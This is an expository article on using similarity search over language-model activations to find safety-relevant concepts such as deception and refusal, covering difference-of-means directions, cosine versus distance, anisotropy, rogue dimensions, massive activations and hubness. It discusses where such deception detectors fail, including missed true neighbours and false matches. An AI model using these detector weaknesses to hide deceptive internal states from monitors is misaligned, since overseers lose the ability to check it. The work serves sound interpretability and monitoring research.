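# How reliable similarity search is for finding safety-relevant concepts in model activations

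## What a similarity search compares

Similarity search finds related items by comparing vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Recommendation systems and document search rely on it, and researchers use it to look for concepts such as deception or refusal inside language models. They start with a vector that represents the concept, score many other vectors by their similarity to it, and keep those with the highest scores. AI safety researchers hope that a model's internal state will give evidence of deception even when its words do not. How reliable the top results are depends on where the vectors come from and what the score measures.

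### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes one vector for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A message of 100 tokens therefore yields 3,200 activations, and whoever runs the search has to decide which of them to compare.

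Most searches read the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a running sum. The activation after a given layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that layer and the earlier ones have added. A layer can also add a vector that cancels earlier content. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. So some of what a search finds at one layer may be gone at the next. Researchers therefore try every layer and keep the one that works best. For a direction that tracks whether a model recognises deception, *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) chose layer 48 of 64 in one model and layer 18 of 24 in another.

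The result also depends on which token's activation is used. A token's activation can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason for using the last token. Other researchers average over many tokens, which makes the result depend less on which token comes last.

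### A deception direction

Interpreting activations as concepts relies on an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another:

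deception direction = mean activation on deceptive texts − mean activation on honest texts

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, did this for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, among them truthfulness and lying. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories on each side, in five languages and ten genres. The stories came in matched twos that shared a setup and differed in the concept, so that topic and cast would mostly cancel in the subtraction. The researchers skipped the first 50 tokens of every story, averaged the activations of the rest, and took the difference. (Their sign convention points towards truthfulness. Reversing it gives a deception direction.)

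How many texts a vector needs depends on its use. With 8 stories a side, the typical vector separated new stories fairly well, scoring a story from the concept's side above one from the opposite side 81 to 93% of the time, depending on the model. But two vectors built from separate sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. This rose to 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories, and to above 0.99 for vectors built from two halves of the full set. A direction can thus be a decent detector with far fewer stories than it needs to be stable enough to compare with other directions. Truthfulness against lying was among the slowest 5% of pairs to stabilize in every model, probably because honest and dishonest characters use much the same words.

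The label "deception" can also refer to different things. Scherbakov and colleagues contrast stories about lying with stories about telling the truth. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, builds a "lying" direction from true and false factual statements, read at the last token of the prompt. *Confidently Deceptive* uses activations from just before a model gives its verdict in a recognition task. A model could represent a character's lie, a false sentence and its own judgement that something is deceptive in three different ways. If so, improving the similarity score would not turn one of these directions into another.

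### Dot product, distance and cosine

The dot product of two vectors, a·b, multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. It grows with the length of either vector and with how closely their directions agree. Euclidean distance, ‖a − b‖, is the straight-line distance between their endpoints. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), so it depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

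These measures can disagree about the winner. Take a query (1, 0) in two dimensions and three candidates:

| Candidate | Dot product | Distance | Cosine | Distance after rescaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3.0 | 3.61 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| (1, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The dot product ranks (3, 3) first, distance ranks (1, 0.2) first and cosine ranks (0.1, 0) first. Once every vector is scaled to length 1, distance and cosine always rank the candidates in the same order. In general, ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b. When both lengths are 1, this becomes 2 − 2cos(a, b), so the distance falls as the cosine rises. Choosing cosine over distance therefore means choosing to ignore length.

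*COSMIC* (2025) identifies refusal directions using cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an activation. It argues that Euclidean distance penalises differences in how strongly a behaviour is expressed, when the researcher cares about which behaviour it is. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes a detector that instead scores each activation by its plain dot product with a deception direction, so a longer activation at the same angle counts for more.

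*COSMIC* also says that cosine doesn't need an "origin-dependent frame", which is true when both vectors are differences between activations but not when they are raw activations. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, and adding (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995 without changing the distance between them. Real activations often share a large offset like this, which is one source of the unevenness called anisotropy. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) measured a baseline cosine of 0.988 on emotionally neutral sentences in Gemma-3. A difference of means mostly avoids the problem because the offset is in both averages and cancels out, but the activations of the texts that a researcher then compares with it still contain the offset.

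### Three searches and three ways to fail

In a text search, the deception direction is the query and the candidates are the activations of texts. Scherbakov and colleagues scored 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages this way and kept the 128 best texts for each side of each concept.

A direction search compares the query with other concept directions. Researchers can use it to study, for example, whether a model handles lying and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) in related ways. Scherbakov and colleagues found that in the model Qwen3-8B, the direction for warmth versus coldness had a cosine similarity of 0.943 with empathy versus indifference and 0.850 with care versus harm. The median over all other concepts was 0.163.

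A feature search compares a text query with the short labels usually attached to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. For example, a search for "deception" returns the features whose labels match. The search often uses a separate text-embedding model to compare the query with the labels, and the score may not depend on the feature's own direction at all.

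Any of these searches can return a false neighbour, an item that has little to do with the concept. In the study by Scherbakov and colleagues, a language model checked the top texts and accepted between 49 and 54% of them. It checked only short spans around the five strongest tokens of each text, so the real share could be higher or lower, but such lists are likely to contain many wrong entries.

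A search can also miss a true neighbour by ranking it too low. The same study does not estimate how often this happened, because nobody checked the texts below the cutoff. This miss rate is the most important number for anyone arguing that a model is free of deception.

Finally, a reader can conclude too much from a correct ranking. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high score may come from a nearby or correlated direction. Barez and colleagues make the related point that finding one direction that turns refusals on and off does not show that the model represents refusal only in that direction.

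A similarity search can return a false neighbour for different reasons. The neighbour may be a hub, an item that turns up near everything. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) traces this problem through earlier work on word, text and image search. Or the liars in the training stories may also have tended to be nervous, so the search returns nervous people. Correcting the vectors might remove the hub, but it would not fix the problem with the stories. Which of these failures come from the geometry of activation space, and which would remain even if that geometry were perfect?

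### What chance alone would give

The simplest model of a perfect geometry has directions spread evenly through the space, which makes it easy to calculate the cosine two random directions would have by chance. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.016 at d = 4,096. At the 768 dimensions common in text retrieval, the standard deviation is 0.036, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses three standard deviations, about 0.108, as its threshold for significance.

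In high-dimensional space, even a small cosine can look significant. With a threshold of two standard deviations, any cosine above 2/√d would count as a sign of a relation, which is 0.031 at 4,096 dimensions. About 2.3% of random directions would exceed that threshold. This is tolerable for a single comparison planned in advance, but a search through 100,000 random candidates would return about 2,300 false matches.

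For a search, the relevant figure is the best score among all the candidates. With N random candidates in d dimensions, it is about √(2 ln N)/√d. For N = 100,000 and d = 4,096, this gives 0.075, which is slightly high; a typical best score would be nearer 0.07. With 1,036 candidates the formula gives 0.058, so having about a hundred times as many candidates raises the best score by less than a third.

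Zhang (2013) proved a stronger result in *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection*. When the numbers are large and the query direction is uniformly random, this figure is an upper bound for the best score however the candidates are arranged, even if they are clustered.

A deception direction comes from the same model as the candidates, so it can't be treated as a random query. Models use some parts of activation space far more than others. The 1,036 concept vectors that Scherbakov and colleagues extracted from Qwen3-8B vary about as much as if they were spread equally over 10.3 dimensions. That implies a root-mean-square cosine of 1/√10.3, or 0.31, between pairs, roughly twenty times the value if they were spread evenly over the whole space. Some of this similarity must come from meaning, since the researchers picked concepts related to alignment and many of them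 overlap. Some may also come from the geometry of the space, but we can't tell from this figure alone how much each contributes.

*SteerCheck* (2026) notes that evenly spread random directions, used as a null distribution, preserve "nothing but scale". Patrawala and colleagues calculated that in Llama 3.1 8B, a cosine of −0.1 between the outputs of adjacent layers is a six-sigma event if directions are evenly spread. When they instead drew each layer's output independently from outputs the model actually produces, a typical case of one layer opposing another was roughly a three-sigma event, which is still unusual but much less so.

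*Confidently Deceptive* found that random directions were surprisingly good detectors. It measured the probability that a direction scores a positive example above a negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The deception-recognition direction reached 0.92 to 0.96, but the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.75 to 0.87. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the 95th percentile was only 0.53 to 0.54.

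Pandey compares lying with sycophancy and also avoids using evenly spread directions as the baseline. Pandey counts an attention head (a component that carries information between tokens) as shared only if the cosine between its outputs for lying and for sycophancy is well above a permutation null, which is the set of scores obtained after reshuffling the data to break any real relation. The reported cosines for single heads range from 0.43 to 0.81. Evenly spread directions would have set a very low bar for them, because at 4,096 dimensions a cosine of 0.1 is already six standard deviations above zero.

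## Measuring how alike unrelated activations look

### The mean cosine of random pairs

To interpret a high cosine similarity between two activations, we need to know how high it is for unrelated texts. The usual way to measure this, introduced by Kawin Ethayarajh in 2019, is to average the cosine similarity between activations at one layer over many random pairs of tokens from a corpus. If activations were spread evenly around the origin, the average would be 0. But in the last layer of GPT-2, almost any two words had a cosine similarity near 1, as Timkey and van Schijndel recount in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021).

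A shortcut gives the same number and makes clear what it measures. Scale every activation to length 1 and average them all. For independent draws, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so

mean cosine of random pairs = ‖average of the scaled activations‖²

The diagnostic therefore measures how far the common centre of the activations lies from the origin. It is 0 for any set of directions that average to zero, even if they use only a small part of the space. The independently drawn layer outputs that Patrawala and colleagues used as a baseline clustered in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions at each layer, yet their mean cosine was −0.004, about the same as if they had used the space evenly.

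*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) adds a second diagnostic, the mean-norm ratio, which divides the length of the mean activation by the average length of the activations. If all activations are equally long, the ratio equals the square root of the random-pair cosine, and in the paper's three models it is close to that value. Across the layers of Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, the cosine ranges from 0.84 to 0.95 and the ratio from 0.92 to 0.97. A ratio well above the square root suggests that a few very long activations dominate the mean.

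### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

We cannot tell from a single number whether the unevenness comes from the whole space or from a few coordinates. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes this point about IsoScore\*, a more elaborate index that measures how much anisotropy there is but not where it lies.

Timkey and van Schijndel found a simple way to locate it. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so a cosine is too, and coordinate i contributes

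contribution of coordinate i = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Averaging this over random pairs and dividing by the mean cosine gives the coordinate's share of the anisotropy. If all 768 coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

They applied this to four models from 2018 and 2019, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for 99.6% of the expected similarity. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Timkey and van Schijndel called such coordinates rogue dimensions. In older word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every context, the largest share from any one coordinate was only 3% in Word2Vec and 10.5% in GloVe.

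A coordinate can contribute most of the average cosine without determining which pairs score higher than others. To test for this, they deleted the top coordinates, recomputed every cosine, and calculated r², the squared correlation between the old and new scores. An r² near 1 means the scores hardly depended on the deleted coordinates, while an r² near 0 means the remaining coordinates give scores almost unrelated to the old ones.

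| Model and layer | Mean cosine of random pairs | Share of the top coordinate | r² without the top coordinate | r² without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |

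BERT has both the lowest mean cosine and the lowest r² in the table. One of its 768 coordinates accounted for nearly all of the differences between its similarity scores, although its mean cosine alone would have made it look like the safest of the four models to search.

The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first-position tokens had a mean cosine similarity above 0.99. For tokens in other positions, the mean was 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa. A search over these activations can easily return tokens that share a position or a punctuation mark with the query.

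### Why a large mean and a large variance do different harm

Suppose activations have three coordinates. The first is a rogue dimension, the second tracks deception, and the third tracks another subject. The query is (10, 3, 0), a related text is (2, 3, 0), and an unrelated text is (10, 0, 3).

| | Related text (2, 3, 0) | Unrelated text (10, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the first coordinate | 0.53 | 0.92 |
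| Contribution of the second | 0.24 | 0 |
| Contribution of the third | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine with the query | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Cosine without the first coordinate | 1 | 0 |

The unrelated text ranks higher, although it has nothing in common with the query except a large first coordinate. This happens because the first coordinate varies, from 2 in one text to 10 in the other.

If the related text also has a first coordinate of 10, making that coordinate constant, its cosine rises to 1 and the unrelated text stays at 0.92. The related text now correctly ranks first, but 0.92 is still a misleading score for a text with no deception in it. When all candidate vectors have the same length and the same value on one coordinate, that coordinate adds the same amount to every score. This moves the scores closer together, near 1, but cannot change their order.

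The condition about length matters because a text at (10, 12, 0) expresses deception four times as strongly as the query, yet its cosine with the query is only 0.83, below that of the unrelated text. With a constant offset, an activation that extends far from the offset gets a lower cosine, even if it extends in the right direction. Activations close to the offset tend to get a higher cosine whatever the query is, which is how an offset can create hubs.

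GPT-2's final layer has both kinds of coordinate. The top one supplies 76% of the mean cosine, but deleting it leaves an r² of 0.82, so it must be mostly a constant. The next two supply only 13% and 8%, but deleting them as well lowers r² to 0.23. Removing only the top coordinate would therefore leave the two more harmful ones in place. Centring may not be enough for the same reason, since it subtracts only the constant part. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates still drove the scores in this layer after centring.

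### Measurements on newer models

Cosine similarities between random pairs of activations are still high. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, measured them in ten models, using pairs of questions with different answers and averaging the activations over each question's tokens. The lowest value was 0.79, for Aya-Expanse-8B. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters had values of 0.87 and 0.88. All five Qwen models were above 0.91, and Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 0.98.

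The same raw score can therefore mean different things in two models. Park and colleagues rescale each cosine s using the random-pair value μ, as (s − μ) / (1 − μ), so that an unrelated pair scores about 0 and an identical pair scores 1. On this scale, a raw cosine of 0.985 becomes 0.93 in Aya-Expanse-8B and 0.28 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The rescaling makes scores easier to read, but it doesn't change the order of candidates within a layer, so it can't correct a ranking that a rogue dimension has distorted.

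*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports much lower values, 0.57 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.47 for Mistral-7B, using the last token. Part of the gap may come from averaging over tokens. The average keeps the shared offset at full size while the differences between tokens partly cancel. If single tokens have a random-pair cosine of c and their deviations from the offset are independent, averages over T tokens have a cosine of

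Tc / (1 + (T − 1)c)

With Mistral-7B's c = 0.47 and T = 20, this is 0.95. Tokens in the same text are related, so the real increase should be smaller. But the questions Park and colleagues used also resemble each other in form, which raises their figures. A baseline for a search should therefore use the same kind of text, layer and way of choosing tokens as the search.

The formula also implies that averages over longer texts lie closer to the offset, which could make long texts look more similar to everything. Diera and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-Coder, the rank correlation between a programming language's similarity to English and the average length of its programs reached an absolute value of 0.96 at one layer. To control for length, they compared only programs of 200 to 800 characters.

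The similarity between unrelated activations also varies by layer. Diera and colleagues measured cosines from 0.74 to 0.97 between random pairs across the layers of CodeLlama. In the Llama models that *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) examined, the cosine between random words jumps at the second layer and then falls. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes a drop in the last layer of language models, most clearly in Pythia.

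For single coordinates, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* measured how much of the total variance the largest one carries in nineteen models that turn texts into vectors:

| Model | Mean cosine of random pairs | Variance share of the top coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.753 | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3.2% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.415 | 0.5% |

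Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 coordinates, so 15% is more than 500 times an equal share. That is still far below the nearly total share of one coordinate in XLNet, although a share of variance and a share of the mean cosine aren't directly comparable. The last two rows have similar mean cosines, but the top coordinate's share is six times as large in Mistral-7B, so the two diagnostics are only loosely connected. Anyone who searches a newer model can run Timkey and van Schijndel's decomposition and deletion test on the activations they already have.

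The most extreme value comes from Mamba-130M, a small model that replaces attention with a state it updates at every token. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.9999 between the model's raw states after unrelated sentences, although a second measurement in the paper gives 0.9992. Rounding becomes a problem at this level because bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, has no values between 0.9961 and 1.

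Wagh and Singh also trained a classifier on the raw state to recognise acceptable English sentences. It put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class, although 322 belonged in the other. They attribute this to the anisotropy, but their other results make that doubtful. Outputs they read from the same model at regular intervals also had a mean cosine of 0.9999, yet a classifier trained on those reached a correlation of 0.25 with the correct labels, close to the 0.27 for RoBERTa's first token, whose mean cosine was 0.9985. A random-pair cosine near 1 makes raw cosine scores nearly useless, but the activations may still contain the information a search needs.

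### Whether attention produces the shared direction

An older explanation of anisotropy is that training repeatedly pushes a language model's vectors for rare tokens in much the same direction, and its activations drift away from the origin. If this were the only cause, models without rare tokens should not be anisotropic.

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found strong anisotropy in models that read and predict only characters or bytes, apparently even more than in character-based models that predict words or word pieces. In the speech models they tested, the mean cosine between activations was at least 0.2 in every layer. It was close to 0 in most image models built on convolutions, which don't use attention in the same way.

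To look for a mechanism, Godey and colleagues took a single transformer block with random weights and added the same vector to all its inputs. The outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs, whatever the size of the added vector, and attention became more concentrated as the vector grew. In attention, the larger the dot product between a token's query vector and another token's key vector, the more the first token draws on the second. In saved checkpoints from BERT's training, the average query and the average key drifted in the same or in opposite directions, which made their dot products larger in magnitude, as attention grew more concentrated. On this account, a shared offset develops because it helps the model focus on a few tokens.

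"Inherent" is too strong a word for this evidence. The untrained block had a small effect, and two of the image models that use attention, MiT and ViT, had low cosines throughout. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, cite a 2024 report by Machina and Mercer that the large Pythia language models are close to isotropic.

Background similarity can inflate a particular comparison even in a model reputed to be isotropic, so it needs to be measured for the vectors being compared. Basavaraj and Kumar measured how closely an attention head's output matches the vector that the head reads from the current token. In Pythia-6.9B, the average cosine was 0.340. When they used the vector from a random earlier token instead, the average was 0.198, or 58% of the original. Across nine models, this background similarity accounted for 48 to 63% of the original cosine.

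### Massive activations

Some coordinates take values far outside the usual range, but only on certain tokens. Sun and colleagues named these values "massive activations" in 2024 and found some up to 100,000 times larger than ordinary values. In GPT-2, Basavaraj and Kumar found that the largest coordinate of an activation averaged 12.9 standard deviations. If the activation's 768 coordinates were normally distributed, the largest would be about 3.6 standard deviations.

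In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) report activation values for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Coordinate 334 has a value of 2,044, averaged over the layers, on the marker that opens every text. Its value is 326 on the next word and 147 on "biology" in a biology question. The average size over all coordinates is about 1.2.

The first token can draw only on itself, so if every text opens with the same marker, the marker's activation is always the same. Roh and colleagues report the same value for it, 2,043.9, in prompt after prompt. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found that the first position also receives about 40% of all attention in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B and 65% in two Llama 3 models. Earlier work explains this by saying that attention heads attend to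 the first position when they have no useful function to perform.

When a search averages over tokens, this constant becomes a measure of text length. In a text of T tokens, the opening marker contributes 2,044/T to coordinate 334, which is 102 for 20 tokens and 10 for 200. Short texts will then resemble other short texts. Leaving out the first token prevents this. Scherbakov and colleagues also avoided it by skipping the first 50 tokens of each story.

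*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) illustrates how much the first token, an opening marker, can change a result. In Gemma-3-12B, this token's activation reaches 11 times the normal length at layer 7. The paper's default measure of effective depth for this model was 17% above a reference value, but it was 27 to 42% below that value with controls such as excluding the first token or scaling all tokens to the same length.

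### Whether the model needs these coordinates

Deleting rogue dimensions before a search may discard information if the model uses them. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether it does by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layer of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT, and they note that zeroing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one.

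Roh and colleagues argue that extreme coordinates are important to a model's performance. They set a coordinate to zero at every layer after the input and tested the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. When they used the coordinate whose removal lowered accuracy most in each subject, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 73.3% to 22.0%, which is no better than guessing among four options. Gemma-2-2B's average fell from 56.5% to 42.0%.

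These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same 50 questions per subject to pick the most damaging of thousands of coordinates and to measure the loss. A fairer test is to pick coordinates by their average size on other questions. In that test, zeroing the largest coordinate lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by 11.4 points. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the largest left accuracy at 35.8%, and zeroing the second largest left it at 23.4%. A few large coordinates are essential to these models, while most of the others make little difference.

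The two studies are compatible, because zeroing a coordinate in the final layer can affect only the prediction that follows directly, while zeroing it at every layer removes it from everything the model computes. Both studies also remove the constant part of a coordinate together with the part that varies. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations are nearly the same in every context and work like a built-in constant. A model can depend on such a constant even if it carries no information about how texts differ. Replacing the coordinate with its average value instead of zero would separate the effects of the constant and varying parts.

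A search depends on the part of the activations that varies, and Roh and colleagues have some evidence that this part carries meaning. In biology questions, 73% of the tokens with the highest values on coordinate 2106 of Gemma-2-2B were biological terms such as "mitochondria". Coordinate 1068 responds to words like "the" and "is". Their description of coordinate 334 as a topic marker is less convincing, because in one biology question its value was 147 on "biology" but also 121 on "the". Even a coordinate that tracks biology perfectly could mislead a search for deception by matching an honest text about cells to a deceptive one.

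Whether the high-variance coordinates carry useful information also depends on the model. Adler and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in activations comes from which token the model is reading. At the input to GPT-2, the share is 40% when coordinates are weighted by their variance and 90% when they are weighted equally, so a few high-variance coordinates hide the token's identity. This is partly because GPT-2 adds position information directly to the activations, which Gemma-2 does not do. At the input to Gemma-2's fifth layer, equal weighting instead lowers the share from 52% to 32%. Standardising, which gives every coordinate the same variance, would therefore make tokens easier to tell apart in GPT-2 and harder in Gemma-2.

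## Measuring whether a few items turn up everywhere

### Counting how often each item comes up

The random-pair cosine is an average, so it can't show whether a handful of items are close to everything else. To find those items, we have to run many searches and count how often each item comes up. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call this count the k-occurrence:

N_k(x) = number of queries that have x among their k nearest neighbours

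When every item is used once as a query, the average k-occurrence (the number of neighbour lists an item appears in) is always k. For example, if 1,000 texts each have a list of 10 neighbours, the lists have 10,000 places in total. A text that appears in 500 of the lists is a hub, and the other 999 texts then appear in an average of about 9.5 lists each.

Researchers usually summarise the counts by their skewness, the average of ((N_k − k) / σ)³, where σ is the standard deviation of the counts. Skewness is 0 if the counts are symmetric around k, and it grows quickly when a few items have much higher counts than the rest. Its maximum is about the square root of the number of items, so values from sets of very different sizes aren't directly comparable. *GICDM* (2026) describes a measure that is easier to interpret, the average k-occurrence of the top 1% of items divided by k. The software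 library *scikit-hubness* (2019) includes tools for this kind of analysis.

Items that no query retrieves are called anti-hubs. A deceptive text that is an anti-hub would stay hidden however many searches a researcher ran. But some items will be anti-hubs by chance, especially when there are fewer queries than candidates. *HypRAG* (Madhu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) searched 100,000 passages with 6,980 queries and kept ten passages per query. With a conventional encoder that averages over tokens, 74.3% of the passages appeared in none of the lists. Random lists would also miss about 50%, and a passage that answers none of the queries ought to be missing. An encoder that represented each passage by a single marker token left out 97.45%. The remaining 2,550 passages filled all 69,800 places, and that is far too few passages for chance to explain.

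### When distances are nearly equal

Hubs can't form in low dimensions because a point can be the nearest neighbour of only a few others: at most 2 on a line, 5 in a plane and 11 in three dimensions. This limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which makes hubs possible but doesn't explain why they appear.

Radovanović and colleagues explain why a few items turn up everywhere using points whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed. In d dimensions, the points' distance from the centre averages about √d, and its standard deviation stays near 0.7 as d grows. Almost all the points therefore lie in a thin shell, and almost all pairs are about √(2d) apart, an effect known as concentration of distances.

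In 100 dimensions, a typical point is 10 from the centre and about 14.1 from the other points. A point only 8.6 from the centre is about 13.2 from the others. That difference of about 0.9 is small, but it is about one standard deviation of the distances from a typical point to the others, so the more central point has an advantage whatever the query. Radovanović and colleagues proved that this advantage grows with the number of dimensions.

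The paper also reports a simulation with 10,000 normally distributed points and k = 5. The skewness of the k-occurrences was 0.1 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. In 3 dimensions, a point's k-occurrence had almost no relation to its distance from the mean. In 20 and 100 dimensions, points closer to the mean tended to have higher k-occurrences, with rank correlations of about −0.88 and −0.87.

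Hubs were less extreme in the paper's 50 real datasets. The skewness correlated more strongly with an estimate of the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of dimensions the data need, than with the number of coordinates (0.80 versus 0.62). Shuffling the values within each coordinate, which destroys the relations between coordinates, raised the skewness in most of the high-dimensional datasets, including from 1.1 to 6.5 in one with 617 coordinates. Since a model's activations vary mostly within a small part of their space, they should have fewer hubs than 4,096 independent coordinates would produce.

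The hubs in real data also tended to be near the centre of a cluster rather than the overall mean. If activations behave the same way, a collection that mixes fiction, code and chat could have separate hubs for each type of text.

### How a shared offset creates hubs under cosine

Cosine similarity solves this problem on centred normal data because it ignores length. The directions of such data are spread evenly around the origin, so none is more central than any other. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports a skewness of 11.62 for normal data in the highest dimension tested, and 0.37 when each vector is scaled to length 1.

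Raw activations usually aren't centred. Suppose that every activation is the sum of the same offset, of length 10, and a residual at a right angle to it that carries the meaning. If the query's residual has length r, the candidate's has length s, and the cosine between the residuals is ρ, then

cosine of the activations = (100 + rsρ) / (√(100 + r²) √(100 + s²))

For a query whose residual has length 3, this gives:

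| Candidate | Length of its residual | Cosine between residuals | Cosine between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 1 | 0 | 0.953 |
| Related text | 5 | 0.4 | 0.908 |
| Text with the opposite meaning | 1 | −1 | 0.924 |

The unrelated text ranks above the related one because it is closer to the offset. Even a text with the opposite meaning ranks above the related one if its residual is short. The related text would rank first only if the cosine between its residual and the query's were above 0.75. The text with the short residual will score between 0.924 and 0.982 for every query of this kind, so it is likely to become a hub.

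If the offset is much longer than the residuals, the formula is close to

1 − (squared distance between the residuals) / (2 × squared length of the offset)

Cosine similarity ranks raw activations almost as Euclidean distance would rank their residuals. As a result, searches over raw activations can still produce the hubs caused by concentration of distances, which cosine removes from centred data.

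If the random-pair cosine is c, an item at the centre, meaning one that points exactly along the average direction, has an average cosine of √c with the others. For Mistral-7B, where c was measured at 0.466, the central item would average 0.683, while an ordinary item would average 0.466. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) proves that the central item is the nearest neighbour of almost all the others if the data vary in enough directions. The effect is weaker when the texts form separate clusters, because a text's neighbours in its own cluster can be closer to it than the central item is.

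The proof is about an item placed exactly at the centre, and an ordinary collection may not contain one. When a search averages over tokens, long texts are the most likely to be close to the centre.

This problem affects a difference-of-means direction less, because the direction contains little of the offset. If such a direction matches the query's residual in the example, the related text scores 0.18 and the unrelated one scores 0, so the related text correctly ranks first. If the direction still points partly towards the offset, texts with short residuals will again have an advantage. Hubs should therefore be a bigger problem when researchers compare raw activations with each other than when they search with a concept direction.

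### Useful hubs in next-token prediction

The main study of hubs in language models is *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, by Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni. They tested OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B on 50,000 20-word passages from each of three datasets: Bookcorpus (books), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and Pile10k (a mixture that includes code and scientific papers). They represented each passage by the last token's activation at the last layer. They set k to 10 and counted an item as a hub if its k-occurrence was at least 100, ten times what it would be if neighbour relations were symmetric.

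To predict the next token, a model takes the dot product of this activation with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities. If these probabilities are used to measure similarity, a context's ten nearest neighbours are its ten most probable next tokens. Every model then had about 500 hubs on every dataset, and the skewness was between 41 and 90. The biggest hub in each case was among the ten most probable tokens for between 11,715 and 19,255 of the 50,000 contexts.

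These hubs are tokens like "the", "and", the comma and the line break, which do come next very often. The rank correlation between a hub's k-occurrence and its frequency in the same dataset was between 0.63 and 0.79. The hubs also depended on the kind of text. For Pythia's predictions on Pile10k, the correlation was 0.71 with token frequencies in Pile10k but only 0.25 with those in Bookcorpus. Nielsen and colleagues also proved that distances based on these probabilities don't concentrate unless the model comes to give all tokens about the same probability.

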